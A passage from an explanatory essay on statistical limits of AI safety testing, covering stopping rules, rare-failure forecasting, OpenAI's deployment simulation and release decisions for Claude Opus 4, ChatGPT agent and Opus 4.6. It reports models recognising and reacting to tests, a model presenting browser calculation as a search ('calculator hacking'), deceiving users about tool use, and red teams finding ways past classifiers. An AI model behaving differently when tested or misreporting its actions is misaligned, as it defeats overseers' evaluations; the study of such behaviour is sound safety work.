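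An observer who already had good reasons to trust the program could claim more, but the claim would then rest almost entirely on those reasons. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours, the observer would essentially have to believe it beforehand. That belief could come from the record of earlier products. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five safe predecessors would give 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. The estimate is probably even more optimistic for frontier models, since developers release each one partly because it can do things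 its predecessors could not.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the death rate for human drivers in the United States as about one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its maker would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rate more exactly, as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

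Kalra and Paddock's report *Driving to Safety* found that demonstrating safety could in some cases take hundreds of billions of miles of driving, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence. Strigini pointed out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout (quoted in Derek Jones's 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strigini still agreed with the conclusion for cases where the only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

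These comparisons somewhat overstate the difficulty of testing AI. A model can answer thousands of test prompts at once, while a test car covers one mile at a time. A developer also may not need a one-in-a-billion rate for every kind of failure, since most bad outputs do little harm. The number of samples needed is a serious obstacle only for failures that are both rare and very harmful, which are the ones capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

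### How optstop decides when to stop measuring

For more common events, testers often run more trials than they need. Pilditch's tool, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released under the name optstop, cuts this waste. It follows these steps:

1. The testers put the tasks in random order and sort them into groups, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark. They also choose how precise they want the results to be.
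2. As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate on each task and for the whole group. Each estimate has a 97% credible interval, which is a range with a 97% probability of containing the true rate if the statistical model is right. The group estimate pools information across tasks, so a task with few attempts borrows some strength from the others.
3. Under the precision rule, optstop stops when the interval is narrower than the testers' target, for instance five percentage points. It can stop repeating one task or end the whole group.
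4. Under the stabilisation rule, it fits a line through the most recent interval widths. If the line is almost flat and shows no sign of steepening, more attempts would add little precision, and optstop stops even though the interval is still wide.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. A five-point target becomes a one-point target. The flatness required by the stabilisation rule also becomes five times stricter.
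6. If no rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tested the caution rule in step 5 on synthetic data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the rule, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With the rule, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

The saving of 57% to 97% comes from the nine trial evaluations, which covered public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and used three kinds of score. Savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, which carry more information per attempt. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the caution rule never applied. None of the nine tested a dangerous capability. Savings would be smaller for evaluations with fewer planned attempts, such as many expensive agent tests.

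The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations of the pass-or-fail method, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. That is tolerable for comparing two models, but a developer whose model is close to a capability threshold would want a wider margin.

optstop ends a measurement and does not decide a release. Pilditch contrasts it with another family of rules that stop when the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. Those rules resemble a release decision more closely, because someone has to specify the alternatives first. With optstop, the testers specify only a width. Suppose a model never succeeds at a dangerous task and the interval shrinks to between 0% and 1%. The measurement is precise enough to stop, but it would still allow ten million successes in a billion attempts. Whether that is acceptable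 depends on how many people will try, how much harm each success does and which safeguards stand in the way.

### What repetition can't fix

Faster computers have eased the limits on sampling since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. They warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software is trustworthy and whether the "oracle", the procedure that marks each output right or wrong, makes mistakes. AI testers have the same problem when they use another model to grade the results.

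Systematic error quickly comes to dominate sampling error as the number of test tasks, n, grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can do 50% of the tasks in some field, but weak tools lower its success rate in the test to 30%. The systematic error is 20 percentage points. The typical sampling error is √(0.3 × 0.7/n), and the typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors.

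| Attempts | Systematic error | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 4.6 points | 20.5 points |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 1.4 points | 20.1 points |
| 10,000 | 20 points | 0.5 points | 20.0 points |

A hundred times as much testing removes only half a point of error, but it shrinks the 95% confidence interval from about 9 points either side of 30% to less than 1 point, so the testers become more certain of a wrong answer. Testers can calculate the sampling error from the test results alone. They can't calculate the systematic error this way, because the results would look the same if the model's true ability were 30%. To estimate it, they need outside evidence, such as a second test with different weaknesses or the same test run on a model whose ability they already know.

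**Weak elicitation** produces this kind of error. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a plain-language account of the optstop tool, reports that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens to bring out a model's full ability, so testers with limited computing must choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. If a model fails mainly because it runs out of budget, more short attempts will only make the low score more precise. Testers could use the computing that optstop saves to give each attempt more tokens.

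Repeating a saturated test, such as the hacking challenges that Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always solved, can only confirm that the tasks are too easy.

**Missing threat scenarios** are harder to notice. A suite of tests about viruses and computer networks can't reveal a danger in a field nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that each new kind of bad behaviour requires a new evaluation, and that the developer has to know which harm to measure. Li and colleagues' method for estimating the chance of meeting a new kind of failure helps only with failures that arise on tasks like those in its sample.

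**Differences between test and use** can make an accurate test result misleading about real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. If users provoke a failure ten times as often as the test prompts do, then after n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is 30/n instead of 3/n, and the test results don't show this difference. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for conditions that make a model fail.

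**Evaluation awareness** is a special case because the difference between test and use is in what the model can tell about its situation. More tests don't help if the model recognises them all, as Kovařík and colleagues' example of the coding assistant showed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, measured how easily a model can recognise tests. The researchers showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

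A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily change its behaviour during one. But Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested, and found them in about 27% of one set of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. In some cases they judged that these thoughts had influenced what the model did, so a developer can't assume that test awareness is harmless.

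Systematic errors are one reason a second run of the same test can be worth nothing in the value-of-information calculation. A developer should therefore repeat a test only while sampling error could still change its decision, then look for a different test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Two recent methods help show whether better kinds of test can reduce all these errors. If they can, a developer will always have another test worth running. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. OpenAI tried to make the evaluation resemble real use.

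Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Testers usually record only whether the model's answer was harmful. But a model that almost always refuses a request may still comply once in a hundred thousand attempts, and some wordings will make it more likely to comply than others. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

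Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues predict how extreme they will be with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, the theory suggests a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. If one query in *n* has a score above ψ, then:

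ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to much larger values of *n*.

Suppose the most effective query in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most effective in a typical thousand has a chance of about 1 in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Under the straight-line rule, it shrinks by a quarter again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the most effective query in 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 2,400, and the most effective in 100,000 about 1 in 340. A developer could predict this rise from a thousand queries, even if it had never seen a harmful answer.

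To check such forecasts, the team generated large sets of queries asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the actual value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

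An error of a factor of ten is large for a release decision, but it may be acceptable when the alternative is the rule of three. Under that rule, a thousand clean answers leave an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, which would allow 300 in 100,000. A forecast might show that the developer should expect far fewer, or that a few queries are likely to produce harmful answers repeatedly. The team also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could become high even when no single query was likely to produce one, because small chances add up over many attempts.

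The method reduces sampling error but not most systematic errors. It assumes that test queries come from the same source as real queries. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, as real ones would. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes little compute but only roughly indicates whether a model would give useful help. The researchers never checked a forecast against a deployment of billions of queries, because generating that many would cost too much. They expect the line to continue at that scale, but they tested extrapolations of at most a thousandfold.

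### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, addresses the difference between testing and real use. Software first removes identifying details from recent conversations with an existing model. OpenAI then picks user messages at random, cuts off each conversation after the chosen message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, and AI graders count how often each known kind occurs. OpenAI uses these rates as forecasts for the new model and checks them after release by applying the same graders to real conversations.

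Williams and colleagues tried the method on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the older models retrospectively.

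In its best-known result, the simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. That comparison covers only forbidden content, because the difficult prompts don't cover other misbehaviour. Across all tracked categories, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

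These figures are encouraging, but the 92% accuracy comes from only 13 cases, and a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. The researchers also selected those cases by how much the rate changed after release, so a developer can't tell before release which of its 20 forecasts belong to that group.

The forecasts of actual rates gave mixed results. Their median error was a factor of 1.5, which is much better than most tests can offer. But a developer could also assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better where rates changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves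 quite differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. However, the developer found out how wrong the forecast was only after release.

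The automated audit has a better record of finding calculator hacking than of measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have revealed it before release, although nobody had written a test for it. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. One fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, is limited evidence that the audit would catch others, but it does show that a different kind of test can uncover a scenario that existing tests missed.

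The simulation also largely avoided the problem of recognisable tests. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. This is harder with agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over the internet. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat such actions on live systems, so it had another model imitate the tools' responses. In the final version, which used 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work, a model trying to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

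Deployment Simulation works much less well for rare dangers. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would occur about a hundred times in a billion messages. Jones and colleagues' method might extend the estimates to somewhat rarer behaviours, and Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for the choice afterwards. Neither helps if the danger comes from a new ability that old conversations don't require. Deployment Simulation's sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and API use.

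A sample of ordinary conversations is a poor test of what a determined attacker could do, because few users are determined attackers. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing and red teaming, and it can't replace the capability tests that show whether a model has crossed a biology or cyber threshold. It also depends on graders that use the model's written reasoning to detect misaligned actions, and they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

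Outside testers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outside tester could therefore get a rough check on common misbehaviour without the company's data.

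Both methods show that when a systematic error persists, a developer can gain by changing the test, and may learn more from the first run of a new kind of test than from the thousandth run of an old one. But the developer also has to learn how far to trust the new test. OpenAI can do this for common misbehaviour by comparing its forecasts with what happens after release. A developer can't wait for a catastrophe to make that comparison, so it has to rely on indirect evidence about how well the test works.

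## What did developers do when their tests no longer settled the question?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent two months later, without knowing whether their models could give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon. Both companies applied their stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests for a different danger, the automation of AI research, and the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

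### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 adds defences against skilled attackers who don't work for a government. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold to need only ASL-2. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wanted the protections in place before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

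Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on several of these tasks, and some outside experts reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer argue that Opus 4 was far below the threshold, but it had not shown that the model was above it either. The company observed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on. The same tests settled the question for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, which improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

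Under Anthropic's rules, a model needed the higher level of protection if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore didn't have to finish the investigation before release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did require a follow-up assessment to rule out a need for anything stronger than ASL-3. Capability tests still mattered for the next threshold up, where the company had no stronger safeguards ready.

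Anthropic hasn't published the total cost of its protections, but it has described the main components. Classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, added what the company called "moderate" computing costs and blocked some legitimate requests. To reduce that problem, Anthropic created a way to exempt trusted organisations after vetting them. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems.

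Anthropic had already spent much of that money by the time Opus 4 was ready, which lowered the maximum value of another test. Before the company built the ASL-3 protections, learning that it didn't need them could have saved the whole cost of building them. By launch, the same finding would only have saved the running costs and avoided blocking requests. Anthropic could also get those benefits later, since it kept the option of removing the protections if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

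Anthropic did rely on safeguards in place of knowing what the model could do, though its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds named in the threshold. It then needed to know how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic couldn't watch a terrorist use the model, but it could attack the classifiers directly. Its red teams and paid bug hunters found a small number of potentially effective ways past them, which the company says it fixed.

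### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can search many web pages, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. It also treated GPT-5 as having High capability in these areas the following month.

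OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the cusp of the threshold, and the new one was slightly better. Each recent improvement looked minor on its own, but OpenAI believed that several together could push a model over the threshold. A developer that only compares each model with its immediate predecessor, which is the capability test that takes the least work, could therefore cross a threshold without noticing.

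The individual biology results pointed in different directions:

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures | The highest of the models compared | Still below the median expert's 42% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No higher than earlier models | All the models beat the human average of 40% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates | Not above the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
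| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 right | OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5 |

More test questions of the same kind wouldn't have shown which comparison matters for a novice with a laboratory and bad intentions. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its answers to questions as close to a specialist's but its performance on multi-step tasks as weaker, so they disagreed with any simple reading of the scores. The model also made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

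SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was partway through assessing the agent when its behaviour apparently changed. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on two sets of questions. Those scores are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked properly.

OpenAI ran one test with novices. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological weapons, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there wasn't one. A smaller effect would have been hard to detect. The participants also used a version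 of the product with safeguards, so their scores are evidence about the safeguarded product but only weak evidence about the underlying model.

As safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran two layers of automated monitoring on all of the agent's traffic, and banned users who tried to get help with weapons. It chose to catch more dangerous exchanges even though this meant blocking more harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of what the second monitor flagged was acceptable. The share of false alarms could well be higher in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are much rarer. False alarms mostly affect biologists, and OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version of the model.

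An OpenAI staff member told Fortune (2025) that the company couldn't say for sure that the model crossed the threshold, but that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". This argument assumes that leaving out needed safeguards would be worse than adding unneeded ones, as does the calculation in which strong safeguards were the best choice at a 20% probability of danger. OpenAI did not publish a probability and may not have needed one for this decision.

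OpenAI kept testing, but it put much of the effort into the safeguards. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates tried to get past them, and the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous requests. OpenAI says it patched all seven, whereas a slightly better estimate of the model's biology score would probably not have led to a change in the product.

### What a longer test would have found

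Researchers were running a better test of the biology question while OpenAI prepared its release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, from late June to late August 2025. They worked on harmless tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

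Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, even with a one-sided test.

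Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the easier tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

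A test on computers produced much more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Neither study is wrong. They measured different things, since a person can know the right answer and still contaminate the cells. A developer relying on the computer tests alone would have concluded that the danger was greater than the laboratory trial suggests.

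If the laboratory trial's results had been available before either release, a company that found them reassuring might have dropped some safeguards and spared legitimate biologists the false alarms. A company worried about a doubling of novices' success could not have used the results to rule that out. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, when the company was already selling Opus 4.6. Waiting for the trial would have meant a long delay and still left the threshold question open, while the safeguards were available immediately.

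The trial is more useful as evidence in later decisions. It gives developers a reason to doubt that scores on computer-based tests translate directly into real-world danger, and it would provide a baseline if someone repeated it with newer models. It isn't enough by itself to show that those models are safe, because models and people's skill in using them have improved since the summer of 2025.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

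By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, so they could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the company's entry-level-researcher threshold. In one task, the model used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of software 427 times faster, beating the 300-fold mark that Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" and that the case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model.

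Unlike those short tests, a researcher's job involves managing a week of ambiguous work, noticing when a plan has failed, and knowing which problems the organisation cares about. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers implying that it could, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant.

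| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with better tools | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic said the five respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. That is plausible, since some had also answered that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic had also surveyed people in maintenance roles, because its most enthusiastic users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who use a model less may know less about what it can do. It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

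In other answers, the employees were less dismissive of the model. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, and several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked judgement and context.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a report arguing that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write such reports for its new frontier models anyway, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about capability. It published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 five days after the release. The extra work was mainly the staff time needed to write it.

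This resembles the precaution taken with Opus 4, as Anthropic itself said. But a classifier blocks dangerous answers even if the company has misjudged the model, while a report helps only if people act on it, for example by fixing weak safeguards it exposes. The report replaced only part of the missing measurement, and Anthropic still relied on judgement to conclude that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release under ASL-3 was correct but that the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for a stronger model.

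Anthropic also used judgement in assessing Opus 4.6's biology results, though it still relied mostly on measurements. On all six computational biology tasks, the model scored too high for the tasks to rule out danger, the first Anthropic model to do so. The company then relied more on a trial in which experts with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus. With the model's help, they made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but it lowered that mark to 1.8 after consulting experts, so experts using a model must now make fewer errors before the result counts as a warning. The average of 6.6 was above both marks. A future average of 3 would fall between them, and whether it counted as a warning would depend on which mark Anthropic used.

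### Apollo Research's missing assessment

Apollo Research examined a separate question, whether Opus 4.6 might deceive or act against the people in charge of it. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo could not learn much without longer experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

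Apollo was right not to issue a clean result from tests that the model could recognise. Such a result would have been weak evidence of safety, and readers might have given it too much weight.

Other results supported Apollo's concern. In findings that Anthropic also published, the UK AI Security Institute asked the model to identify which of two conversations was a test. Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of the Institute's own scenarios, down from 11.0%. A tester who relied on what the model said could therefore have thought the problem was shrinking, even though the model had become better at recognizing tests.

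The longer experiments might have shown how the model behaved when it couldn't identify a test. A bad result could have justified closer monitoring or a delay, but nobody knows how valuable the experiments would have been. Anthropic released the model based on its own audits, its experience of internal use and the Institute's limited testing, and it added no new safeguard to replace Apollo's assessment.

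### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the staff survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the overall danger from its models. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR examined that argument between March and April and published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

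METR's most damaging criticism was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest probability an employee could choose for replacement within three months was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Fifteen such answers could not show a developer whose switching probability was 5.6%, as in the invented release example, whether the model was above or below that figure. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

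The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose first answers implied more danger. METR found no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges, and it classed this as a minor issue. It was more concerned about whether employees could give reliable answers at all, because its own trials of software developers had made it doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

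One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

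METR's broadest objection was that a model could be dangerous before it could completely replace a researcher, and a larger survey with better questions would not have answered this. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose what to study, research might speed up enormously even though no model could do the whole job. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

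METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model substantially automating any risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

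The months of public use provide some evidence, because thousands of skilled people had strong reasons to try to automate their work. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside an AI company, where research could speed up without any public sign. They also came too late to justify the release. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6 as far as METR could tell, but that doesn't show that the survey was a good enough basis for the decision. It might have produced the same reassuring answers about a model much closer to the threshold.

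Outside review improved on Anthropic's judgement in this case. METR saw unpublished material, found an error in the reporting and reached its own conclusion. The arrangement let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made all these judgements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the new version with the old.

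| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't provide adequate protections | An implied promise to pause, with an exception if competitors lacked similar protections | No promise to pause |
| Next threshold for AI research | Doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Duty on reaching it | A written case that risks are acceptable | Pursuing the relevant goals in a public safety plan |
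| Protecting models from theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Regular reporting on overall risk | None of this kind | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those were more effective and no more expensive to apply. It has since revised the details several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

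Under the new research threshold, Anthropic no longer had to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher, the question its staff survey had tried to answer. The new definition partly addresses METR's objection, because it would count a dramatic acceleration even if people still directed the work. But the new threshold is harder to reach than the old one, because Anthropic had previously used the same measure for the next threshold up. A model in the earlier gray zone would now fall below the new threshold.

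Anthropic's main defence of the new policy is that one company can't keep the risk from AI low by itself. If it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose its place at the frontier and, in its view, its ability to do useful safety research. Its second argument is that the old policy discouraged honest judgments. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the people interpreting ambiguous tests had a reason not to declare it.

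That incentive matters most when tests no longer settle the question, because the evidence is then consistent with either answer and only one of them brings expensive requirements. The Opus 4.6 survey is a mild example at most. Crossing the entry-level-researcher threshold would have required little beyond the sabotage report that Anthropic wrote anyway, so the company had little to gain by finding that the model hadn't crossed it. It would have had more to gain at the higher thresholds, which called for security against governments.

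Williams and Freund accept that the incentive was real. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger from everyone else's. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed.

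Williams and Freund worry, however, that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and visible warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended the release would attract less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might weaken their own without publishing anything in return. Some people had understood the old promise as binding and now trust the company less. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it.

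Value-of-information analysis shows a drawback to the honesty argument. If declaring a threshold crossed triggers nothing burdensome, the company has less reason to avoid the declaration, but the test also has less influence on what the company does. The test's value then depends on whether somebody else, such as a regulator, a customer or the company's board, acts on the published result. They need a way to check that result, and the new policy requires an outside review only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight powers, can also request a review, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

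## When has further testing changed a decision, and when has testing itself done harm?

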